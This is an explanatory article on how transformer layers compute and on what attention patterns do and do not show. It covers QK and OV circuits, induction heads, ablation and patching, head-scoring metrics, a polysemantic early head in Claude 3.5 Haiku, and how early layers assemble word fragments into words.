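# Interpreting what transformer layers compute, and when attention patterns are sufficient evidence

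## What do the parts of a transformer layer do, and what does an attention pattern show?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer design in 2017, and most large language models still use some version of it. People choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes down what the weights do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out from the weights and the network's internal values, and to describe it in a way that a person can follow.

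At every layer, a transformer computes tables of weights, called attention patterns, that show how much each position in the text draws on each position available to it. These tables are unusually easy to inspect, since anyone can plot one over a sentence and start guessing what the layer is for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace a wave of this plotting to around 2019, along with a dispute over whether attention explains a model's internals at all. Judging that dispute requires knowing how a layer produces these tables and what else it computes.

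### Tokens and the residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a learned table. The 12-layer model trained in *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) uses vectors of 768 numbers. The model keeps one vector per token position, and each layer updates these vectors with two sublayers, attention first and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each sublayer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

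Much of this vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a sublayer adds stays there for every later sublayer unless something cancels it. A sublayer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix that picks out some directions, and "writes" to it by adding a vector. A head uses far fewer dimensions than the stream has (64 against 768 in the model above), so two heads can easily write in separate directions and hardly interact.

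### The attention sublayer

Attention is the only place where information crosses from one position to another. An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel, 12 of them per layer in Fittschen and colleagues' model, and each head has four weight matrices: query $W_Q$, key $W_K$, value $W_V$ and output $W_O$. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, as a row vector, and $d_h$ for the width of the head. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head gives each pair of positions $i$ and $j \le i$ a score:

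$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$$

The vector $x_i W_Q$ is the query of the position that receives information, and $x_j W_K$ is the key of a position that might supply it. The score is high when the two line up. A softmax then turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

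These $a_{ij}$ are the attention pattern. Each row sums to one, so more weight on one position leaves less for the others, and a head must attend to something. Elhage and colleagues found that heads without a good match often put their weight on a default position, such as a special token at the start of the text.

With the weights in hand, the head adds this vector to the residual stream at position $i$:

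$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

Researchers call $W_{QK}$ the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$ the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends there.

Real models also normalise each vector before a sublayer reads it, which mostly just rescales it. Many use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the QK circuit then contains a rotation $R_\tau$ between the query and key matrices, where $\tau$ is the distance between the two positions. In effect, the head has a different QK matrix for every distance, so it can favour the previous token whatever the tokens are.

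### The MLP sublayer

Once all the heads have added their outputs, the MLP sublayer takes the updated vector $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ at each position and transforms it without consulting any other position:

$$\text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}}) = g(x_i^{\text{mid}} W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ maps the vector to a longer one, whose entries are the neurons. The function $g$ acts on each neuron separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to the width of the stream, where the model adds it to the stream's current value. There are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions $d$, so the two MLP matrices have $8d^2$ weights, compared with $4d^2$ in the attention sublayer. This is why MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Newer designs, including Fittschen and colleagues' model, add a gate that multiplies each neuron by a second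 value computed from the same vector.

The nonlinearity $g$ matters a great deal here. Without it the two matrices would multiply out to one, and the sublayer could only apply a fixed linear map. With it, a neuron can respond to a combination. Elhage and colleagues mention that a tokenizer may split "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" when no space comes before the name. Suppose one direction in the stream has value 1 when the current token is "alph", and another has value 1 when the previous token was "R". A neuron that adds the two, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero will output 1 when both hold and 0 in every other case. No weighted sum of the two directions can do that. Note, though, that the second direction exists at this position only because an attention head put it there. (Another common reading treats the neurons as entries in a memory, with $W_{\text{in}}$ as the lookup and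 $W_{\text{out}}$ as the stored content.)

The theory also covers MLPs worst. Elhage and colleagues developed their framework on toy models with only attention sublayers, and they called the omission of MLPs a major weakness. They had found it hard to form hypotheses about most MLP neurons.

### Why the pattern shows only half of a head

$W_{OV}$ does not appear in the formula for $a_{ij}$, so replacing a head's OV circuit with random numbers would not change its attention pattern, given the same input vectors. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which one runs the model once to record every attention pattern, then runs it again with those patterns held fixed. In an attention-only model, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens (normalisation aside). In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) describes the QK side as a readable "where" and the OV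 side as the opaque "what", and adds that most interpretability work on attention has read the pattern.

A token that gets most of a head's attention can still contribute less to its output than another token. Suppose a head at some position gives weight 0.9 to token A and 0.1 to token B, which takes a score gap of only about 2.2. If the OV circuit turns A's vector into one of length 0.1 and B's into one of length 5, A contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the output and B contributes one of length 0.5.

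| | Attention weight | Length of the vector the OV circuit produces | Length of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Token B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

An attention plot shows this head attending almost entirely to A, but its output comes mostly from B, whose contribution vector is more than five times as long as A's.

The effect is real, though smaller than in the example. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these lengths in BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions. The separator token between passages received very large weights but had short vectors, so it contributed little. This fits the default-position behaviour above, because the softmax weights must sum to one, and weight placed on a tiny vector has little effect on the output. In the head with the most variation, lengths ran from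 0.96 to 12.66, a factor of about 13 rather than the 50 in the example. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of the mean. So for most pairs of ordinary words in BERT, the weights probably do show which word contributes more, and the errors mainly involve special tokens and punctuation.

Length is itself a crude measure. A long vector that points in a direction no later sublayer reads has no effect on the prediction.

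### Composition and the induction circuit

Heads also build on each other. An early head's output lands in the residual stream, and a later head may read it when forming its queries, its keys or its values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Take the key case. If an early head has written into position $j$, then the later head's score for attending from $i$ to $j$ contains the extra term

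$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\; x_i\, W'_{QK} \Big( \sum_{k \le j} a_{jk}\, x_k W_{OV} \Big)^{\!\top}$$

where $W'_{QK}$ belongs to the later head and everything inside the brackets to the early one. The score for position $j$ now depends on some other position $k$, to which the later head may give no weight at all. Q-composition works the same way on the query side. V-composition leaves the later head's pattern alone and changes its cargo: the head passes on what the early head fetched, so information travels in two hops.

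The standard example is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. Fittschen and colleagues trace it on the string "a b c a b", where the natural continuation is "c".

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | a | b |
| What the previous-token head adds | | "preceded by a" | "preceded by b" | "preceded by c" | "preceded by a" |

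In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a record of that earlier token to the current position. Position 2 then holds both "c" and "preceded by b". In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the final "b" at position 4 and its keys from the "preceded by" information. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head attends there, and its OV circuit copies "c" towards the output, which raises the logit of "c". This does not depend on what the tokens mean. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) observe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the rule works for any pair of tokens and needs heads in two different layers, so one-layer models do not have it.

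The induction head's pattern is informative but incomplete on its own. In the row for the final "b", the head attends to "c" at position 2, which is the token the model goes on to predict. But it attends there because the earlier "b" is at position 1, and position 1 gets no weight in that row. The previous-token head's pattern is even less helpful on its own. It shows that the head attends one position back, but not that a later head depends on the result.

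The circuit is understood well enough to build by hand. Fittschen and colleagues wrote it into an otherwise random model, using a few statistics measured on a model already trained on English, and then trained the resulting model on 30 million words. It reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 70.5, compared with 88.4 for a model that started from purely random weights and 70.9 for one that started from the English-trained model's own layers.

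Trained models are messier. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a bug in their analysis and found that two of their induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. In a four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues analyzed, the clearest previous-token head put only about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and other heads in the same layer also served this function. "Previous-token head" describes a tendency, and Fittschen and colleagues apply the label to any head whose average attention to the preceding position exceeds 0.5.

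### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers use ablation to test whether a head's output matters. Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros or with an average over many inputs, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. If the behaviour changes, the model depended on that output in some way.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting an internal value during one run with the value saved from a run on a different input. If the output shifts towards what the other input would have produced, the copied value carried information relevant to the difference between the two outputs. The example in *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter copies a value from the first run into the second and checks whether the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

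The conclusion drawn from an ablation can depend on what replaces the component's output. When Fittschen and colleagues zeroed the first MLP sublayer of their English-trained model, a previous-token head in the next layer almost stopped attending to the previous token, with its attention dropping from 0.99 to 0.03. When they used the MLP's average output instead, that attention was 1.00. The head needed only the same fixed vector from the MLP at every position. Zeroing alone would have suggested that the head relied on the MLP for information about the text.

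Damage and use are therefore different findings. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) score heads on both in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They changed how often two symbols occurred in a prompt and measured how much this shifted the preference of Pythia-410M, a small open model, between two answer words. For one ordering of the symbols, ablating a single head removed 91% of the effect, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads from the same layer. Patching in that head's average output from the opposite condition reproduced the effect almost fully (0.97 out of 1).

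### Four different claims

Someone who has looked at an attention pattern and says what a layer "does" may be making any of four claims. With the previous-token head as the example, they are:

1. **Where the head looks.** At position 2 it attends to position 1. The attention pattern measures this directly.
2. **What the head moves.** It copies the identity of the token at position 1. This depends on the OV circuit and on what the vector at position 1 contains. Past the first layer that vector may hold a good deal about other tokens, because earlier heads have written to it, so attending to the position of "b" is not the same as fetching "b".
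3. **Whether the model uses it.** Some later sublayer reads the copied information and the prediction depends on it. Only an intervention such as ablation or patching can show this.
4. **What algorithm the layer carries out.** The layer labels each token with its predecessor so that a later head can find repeats.

The fourth claim can fail even when the other three hold. A head that attends to the previous token, copies that token's identity and affects the output could be the first half of an induction circuit, or it could be supplying "R" to the neuron that activates on "Ralph". Its attention pattern would be the same in both cases.

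## How do researchers infer what an early layer does from its attention patterns?

An attention pattern shows only where a head attends, so researchers have to guess what the layer does. They typically run the model on a lot of varied text, score every head on a few simple metrics, pick a head with an extreme score and read the passages where it attends most strongly. Then they form a hypothesis and test it on inputs that might disprove it.

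*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes much of this workflow and the tool Anthropic built for it. Researchers no longer need special access to follow this workflow. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a version of the tool that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research.

### Scoring the heads

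Nobody reads 36,000 plots, so the metrics come first. Each one is an average over certain entries of the attention pattern. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses six:

| Metric | Attention from the current token to |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | the position just before it |
| Duplicate-token | an earlier occurrence of the same token |
| Induction | the token after an earlier occurrence of the same token |
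| First-token | position 0 |
| Self | its own position |
| Local | the positions two to five back |

The induction metric needs text with repeats. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the standard recipe: take $N$ common tokens (1,000 in this case), write the sequence out twice, and average

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

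In each weight $a_{i,j}$, position $j$ is the one just after the previous copy of the token at position $i$. Researchers usually choose the tokens at random so that neither grammar nor topic can draw a head's attention to position $j$. Luger and colleagues instead compute the score on ordinary text, which shows how much a head attends this way in practice but allows other cues to affect the result.

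Xu divides each raw score by what a head would give the target if it spread its attention evenly, and requires a ratio of at least 30 before labelling a head. With one target in a 256-token sequence, that is an attention weight of about 12%, which is not a demanding standard. (Xu also reports previous-token ratios in the millions. The stated formula cannot produce those at this length, so the baseline in practice was probably something else.)

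These labels, and therefore published counts of "induction heads", depend somewhat on the input text and on how the metric is defined. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigned roles to 1,088 heads from metrics like these, and the labels agreed across different draws of the input examples for 77–87% of heads. Its "induction score" also measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which is Xu's duplicate-token metric. Switching to the usual definition left 86.9% of heads in the same class.

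Attention patterns are also harder to interpret because many heads attend to the first token by default when no other token is relevant. In Pythia-410M and the billion-parameter models that Xu tested, at least 70% of heads scored highest on the first-token metric. Sorting heads by their highest-scoring metric therefore hides the induction heads, so Xu instead keeps every head that passes the threshold for the behaviour of interest, whatever else it does. Anthropic's *headvis* code excludes position 0 when finding a head's strongest attention. Early layers are mostly unaffected, as Xu found no first-token heads in the first two layers of any model at any point in training that he sampled.

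### Reading examples

After ranking the heads, the researcher looks at where a high-ranking head attends in actual text. Lin and Chanin searched the 192 heads of Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small open model, for high induction scores, then looked at one such head on a passage that keeps repeating the species name "Glenea anticepunctata". From each piece of the name, the head attends to the token that followed that piece the last time it appeared. This pattern makes it fairly easy to form a hypothesis about what the head does.

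Examples with the strongest attention are a biased sample, though, because they leave out cases where a hypothesis predicts that the head will attend but it doesn't. Anthropic's code partly corrects for this by sorting passages into ten bands by how strongly the head attends and sampling from each band. It also lets researchers type in new text, which is usually the quickest way to find out that a hypothesis is wrong.

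Xu regards choosing heads by the metric alone as unsound, and then compares the effect of ablating the chosen heads with that of ablating random heads from the same layers.

### Why the first layer is the easiest to read

In the first layer, the residual stream at each position holds only the token and, in some models, its position. The attention score between two positions therefore depends only on the two tokens and where they are. Researchers can compute it for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary without running the model. From the second layer on, the residual stream also includes the outputs of earlier layers, so the same two tokens can get different scores in different passages. Luger and colleagues report that patterns in Claude 3.5 Haiku are harder to read in the middle layers than in the early ones.

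Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, carried out this kind of reading on the first layer of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 12-layer model from 2019. GPT-2 has a learned vector for every position in the text and adds it to the token's vector. After normalisation, the head reads

$$x_i = \frac{e_i + p_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the vector for the token at position $i$, $p_i$ is the vector for the position itself, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the entries of their sum. GPT-2 also adds a constant vector, or bias, to each query and key. The key's bias changes every score in a row by the same amount, and softmax ignores such a shift, so it drops out. The query's bias $b_Q$ does not. Writing $b$ for $b_Q W_K^\top$ and multiplying everything out gives six terms:

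$$\sqrt{d_h}\; s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W_{QK} e_j^\top + p_i W_{QK} p_j^\top + p_i W_{QK} e_j^\top + e_i W_{QK} p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, e_j^\top + b\, p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

| Term | What it compares | What Kamoda and colleagues found in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| $e_i W_{QK} e_j^\top$ | current token and earlier token | In some heads, high for tokens that belong together; in others, high for identical tokens |
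| $p_i W_{QK} p_j^\top$ | current position and earlier position | Goes up and down in waves, and is high for nearby positions |
| $p_i W_{QK} e_j^\top$ | current position and earlier token | Small effect |
| $e_i W_{QK} p_j^\top$ | current token and earlier position | Small effect |
| $b\, e_j^\top$ | earlier token alone | In several heads, favours rare tokens |
| $b\, p_j^\top$ | earlier position alone | Rises steadily along the text, so it favours recent positions |

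They judged the size of each effect by subtracting a term from the scores and measuring how far the attention weights moved.

The first term bears on word fragments. GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". Kamoda and colleagues fixed "iens" as the current token and ranked all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary by this term. In head 7, the top two were " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the tokens " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael" ranked high in the same head. In head 4, the top match for "tarian" was "Liber".

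To go beyond examples, they checked whether the tokens that rank highly are the ones that really come before the current token in a large collection of web text. Their measure was AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Averaged over current tokens, the 12 heads scored as follows:

| Head | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
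|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Three or four heads stand out, and the others range from weak to worse than chance. Some of the low scores make sense, because head 1 gives its highest scores to copies of the current token, and tokens rarely follow themselves. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) support this explanation in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, a separate study of the same model. They scored GPT-2's heads by their behaviour and labelled heads 1 and 5 of the first layer as duplicate-token heads. These heads have two of the three lowest scores in the table.

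The AUROC is a slightly loose test of word assembly, however, because it counts any common pair of tokens, including "of" before "the" as well as "sap" before "iens". A head with a high score has learned which tokens tend to be neighbours, whether or not they are fragments of the same word.

The rest of the bias comes from the two purely positional terms, which add up to a strong preference for recent tokens. When Kamoda and colleagues ran GPT-2 on real text, head 7's average attention from position 500 closely followed the predicted curve, but head 1's did not. They attribute the mismatch to head 1's token term, which spans a much wider range of scores than its position terms and overrides them. So even in the first layer, position alone can fail to predict a head's attention.

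The decomposition also gives a mechanical reason why the head attends to the first token. The vector for position 0 has an unusually large variance, which makes $\sigma_0$ large. The head's raw score for that position is negative, and dividing it by $\sigma_0$ brings it closer to zero, above the scores for other positions. As the text gets longer, the scores of nearby tokens can exceed it.

Many current models have no query or key biases, so the last two terms vanish. Models that also use rotary position embeddings have no $p_i$. Position enters through the rotation $R_\tau$ instead, and the first-layer score becomes $e_i W_Q R_\tau W_K^\top e_j^\top$, up to scaling. This score depends only on the two tokens and the distance between them, so researchers can still compute it from the weights, but it no longer separates into a sum of token and position terms. Kamoda and colleagues also note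 that a model should combine "sap" and "iens" but leave a whole word alone, and that the preference for recent tokens applies to both. They did not find what switches this preference off for whole words.

Past the first layer, weights alone support only coarser guesses about what a head does. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) computes one number per head that reflects how strongly the head depends on the rotary embedding. Across four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, this number's rank correlation with the induction score was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads always had low values, but so did many other heads. The number can therefore narrow the search for induction heads, but researchers still have to look at the attention patterns to identify them.

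### Do early layers work locally?

GPT-2's first layer fits the broader idea that early layers mainly gather information from nearby tokens. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) hypothesised four stages of inference, starting with this local gathering. In the first stage, detokenization, the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. In the second, feature engineering, it builds more abstract properties of the text. In the third, prediction ensembling, many components together turn those properties into candidates for the next token. In the fourth, residual sharpening, the last layers remove what no longer helps.

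Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Most of these changes preserved 72–95% of prediction accuracy, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic. These results led them to hypothesize that early layers gather local context. If so, early heads should put more weight on nearby tokens, so they measured the share of attention that goes to the previous five positions at each depth. The share was larger in the early layers. Attention outputs also had larger norms than MLP outputs in the first few layers, and smaller norms later on.

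That is decent evidence that the attention is local, but weaker evidence for detokenization. Heads that attend to nearby tokens could be assembling words, serving an induction circuit or tracking simple grammar. In Pythia-2.8B, Lad and colleagues found a layer-2 head that attends from the last piece of a four-token word most strongly to its first piece, three positions back. The five-token share cannot distinguish this head from a previous-token head. Lad and colleagues also caution that the stages overlap and that averages over many tokens can hide what happens to particular kinds of token. Patching gives better evidence on word assembly. Busigin and Pinter (2026) used it in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* to trace word assembly to a two-stage process in layer 1 of Llama2-7B.

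Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much each sublayer changes the residual stream. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems and divided the length of each sublayer's output vector by the length of the residual stream vector at that point. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. They also found that the first layer writes almost at right angles to what is already in the stream, and took this as a sign that it integrates neighbouring tokens. This seems weak evidence, because a right angle means only that the layer adds something new, which could come from the previous token or from a hundred tokens back.

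Their skipping experiment is more informative. When they skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later positions, layers in the second half made little difference, except for a few at the very top. So most of the information later tokens use from earlier ones is in place by the middle of the network. This is consistent with attention gathering information early, where "early" means in the first half of the model.

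Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, found something similar in Pythia-410M. They removed the attention output from some layer onwards at every position except the last. Predictions at the positions they tracked generally changed less when the removal began at a later layer. They then removed either attention or the MLPs at all positions and tracked the rank of the intact model's top token. Removing the MLPs from a shallow layer onwards worsened that token's rank by several orders of magnitude, while removing attention worsened it much less. They present results for two prompts and one model. Because each removal also takes out every later sublayer of the same kind, the experiment cannot isolate what the early ones contribute.

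If early heads work locally, heads that retrieve distant tokens should be in later layers. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found this pattern in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, where almost all the strong long-range retrieval heads were in the second half of the network. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) scored the 192 heads of a model that compresses its keys and values and found a similar split, with the previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 and all five induction heads in layer 12.

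Other results do not fit so well:

- In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the previous-token heads with the strongest links to induction heads include one in the fifth layer and one in the sixth, of 12. A head can be very local without being very early.
- *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a language model in which every layer gave about 5.5% of its attention to the current token and 4% to the previous one, with no clear trend by depth.
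- *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) compared the output vectors of heads at different positions in a 12-layer model. Similar outputs were spread across all distances in the early layers and were closest together in the middle ones. This is a different quantity from attention weight, so it does not contradict Lad and colleagues directly.
- *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) plotted both layers of a tiny transformer on arithmetic expressions. A few positions near the start took almost all the attention, and there was no band of weight around the current token.

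Early layers in trained language models therefore tend to attend to nearby tokens, but the architecture does not guarantee this. It is a reasonable first guess about an unfamiliar model, and running the model once over some text is enough to check it.

### A head with three jobs

One early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, shows both the procedure at its best and one of its limits. Researchers first found it while studying how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. In that work, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, they traced the decision to features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current one. A feature is a direction in the model's vectors that represents a recognisable property. The head helps compute the line width by attending from one newline to an earlier newline.

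Luger and colleagues then looked at the same head on ordinary text, and found it doing other things as well:

- **Years.** The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Split words.** "Interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the second piece to the first.
- **Newlines.** This is the behaviour already known from the line-breaking work.

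Few strong examples fell outside these three kinds of token. But the head might still treat different kinds identically. For example, it might treat "776" and "ability" both as second halves of something, which a list of tokens would not reveal. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote most strongly. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The years, words and newlines fell into separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs.

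This made them fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning it carries out several unrelated behaviours. They use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to test them, because the directions with the most variation may not affect the attention scores, and behaviours that overlap in those directions may separate in others. They think a more direct test would be to split the head into several heads with one behaviour each and show that these heads together reproduce the original.

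The year behaviour looked like the simplest of the three, but when Luger and colleagues put every year into one fixed prompt and measured the attention, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had earlier broken individual attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features, and found "current token is 1" on the key side matched with the particular three-digit ending on the query side, which suggested a rule covering 1000 to 1999.

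Neither the plots nor the feature analysis gave any sign of a cut-off, because each strong example was a year for which the rule worked, and no number of those would show where it stops. The sweep needed only one prompt and a list of numbers. Most of the hypothesis still holds, since the head does connect the halves of all but the last 13 split years. An error of this size might be harmless in a description of the layer, but it would matter to someone who wanted to predict the model's behaviour on a text about 1990.

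A study of how a four-layer attention-only model completes documentation for Python functions found an earlier polysemantic head. Head 4 of layer 1 attended to the last few tokens at some points in the prompt and behaved as an induction head at others. Follow-up work tried to sort about five million rows of the head's attention pattern, taken from 5,000 passages of web text and code, into simple categories. The most common was attention to recent tokens, followed by attention to special tokens at the edges of the text, where the head effectively does nothing. A large share of rows fitted no category. For two kinds of line break followed by indentation, about 87% of rows were unclassified, and many of those seem to show attention from one indented line to a more deeply indented one.

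In this case, the experimenters also ran an ablation for each behaviour. At the one position where the behaviour should matter, they forced the head to attend only to the first token and checked whether the model still ranked the obvious next token first.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct, head intact | Correct, head ablated | Mean probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
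| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Doing the same at other positions had little effect. The head therefore does at least three things, depending on the surrounding text. A researcher who had studied it only on repeated sequences would have called it an induction head, and ablating it on those sequences would have confirmed the label.

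## How do early layers combine word fragments into words?

A tokenizer splits words into common strings, regardless of meaning. Llama 2, an open model from 2023, receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that none of these pieces means "north" or "east". "Hawaii" is two tokens with a capital letter and four without. Nobody could work out what "patrolling" means from "pat" and "rolling", so a model must learn that combination separately.

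Detokenization, the assembly of word fragments into words, is the best-tested case of attention gathering information and an MLP combining it. It mostly has to happen at the last fragment, because a position cannot use information from later positions, and a first fragment such as "n" could begin thousands of words.

### The earlier evidence

The term dates from 2022, when interpretability researchers found early-layer neurons that activate on the last piece of a split word, such as the "ing" of "Trending". The models used a nonlinearity designed to make neurons easier to interpret.

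*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched the Pythia models for neurons that respond to one of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", but not to either word in other combinations. Many neurons separated the two cases almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also activated for large numbers of unrelated phrases. However, the summed activation of three neurons that all respond to "social security", but otherwise to different things, separated the term almost perfectly from every other combination in the data. This works partly because only one phrase of a given length can end at any token, so the neurons never have to represent two of them at once.

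In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the whole word can be decoded from its last fragment. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and split them at random, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the residual stream at the last fragment with the model's input vectors for every token in the vocabulary. At the best layer, around layer 15, the original word's vector was the closest more than 80% of the time, and for 93.2% of words it was the closest in at least one layer.

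Words that the tokenizer always splits have no input vector to compare against. For these, Kaplan and colleagues put the last fragment's internal vector in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and checked whether the model wrote out the word. For 77.4% of the words, it did so with the vector from at least one layer. Some of the failures may come from the method, since it makes the model read an internal vector as an input, which never happens in training.

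Their attention measurements are consistent with this. In 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first during the initial two or three layers, after which the attention weight fell by up to 90%. Single-token words also attended to the token before them in those layers, but much less strongly.

They also removed the MLP outputs that most resembled the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could decode fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. This test is partly circular, because they chose the outputs by their resemblance to the word's vector and then looked for that vector. A second test avoids this problem by measuring how often Llama 2 names a country's capital when the country's name is split in two. It did so for 88% of the names with nothing removed, 74% with random MLP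 outputs removed, and 41% with the outputs resembling the whole word removed.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear classifiers, or probes, to identify nearby tokens from the residual stream at one position. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the preceding tokens and on the current token dropped sharply in the early layers. The drop did not occur at "Star". They interpret this as the model overwriting the fragments with the word. That seems likely, though a linear probe can also fail because the information has moved to directions the probe doesn't read. The drop is a poor detector of words. When they used it to pick out word-like sequences in Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences found using Llama 2 7B were multi-token words or names, but only 5% of those found using Llama 3 8B were. With both models, this method missed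 nearly all the multi-token words in the articles.

All of this suggests that something assembles words in the early layers. It does not establish what attention contributes and what the MLPs contribute.

### Swapping fragments between words

Busigin and Pinter addressed that question in June 2026 with activation patching. They took 8,933 English words that Llama 2 7B can read as a single token, and ran each one both whole and artificially split. Their measure of success, which they call canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors near the end of the network:

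$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(r^{\text{split}},\, r^{\text{whole}}\right)$$

Here $r^{\text{split}}$ and $r^{\text{whole}}$ are the residual streams at the last fragment and at the single token, both after the next-to-last layer. A value near 1 means the model ended up representing the fragments much as it represents the single-token word.

Canonicity correlates fairly well with the model's behaviour. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. The failures can often be explained. For example, the model correctly predicts words like "technology" after "ad" + "vanced", but after "advance" + "d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

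They then built about 12,700 pairs of split words. In each pair, the words share one fragment and the model reconstructs one word much better than the other:

| Shared fragment | Reconstructed well (canonicity) | Reconstructed badly (canonicity) |
|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) |

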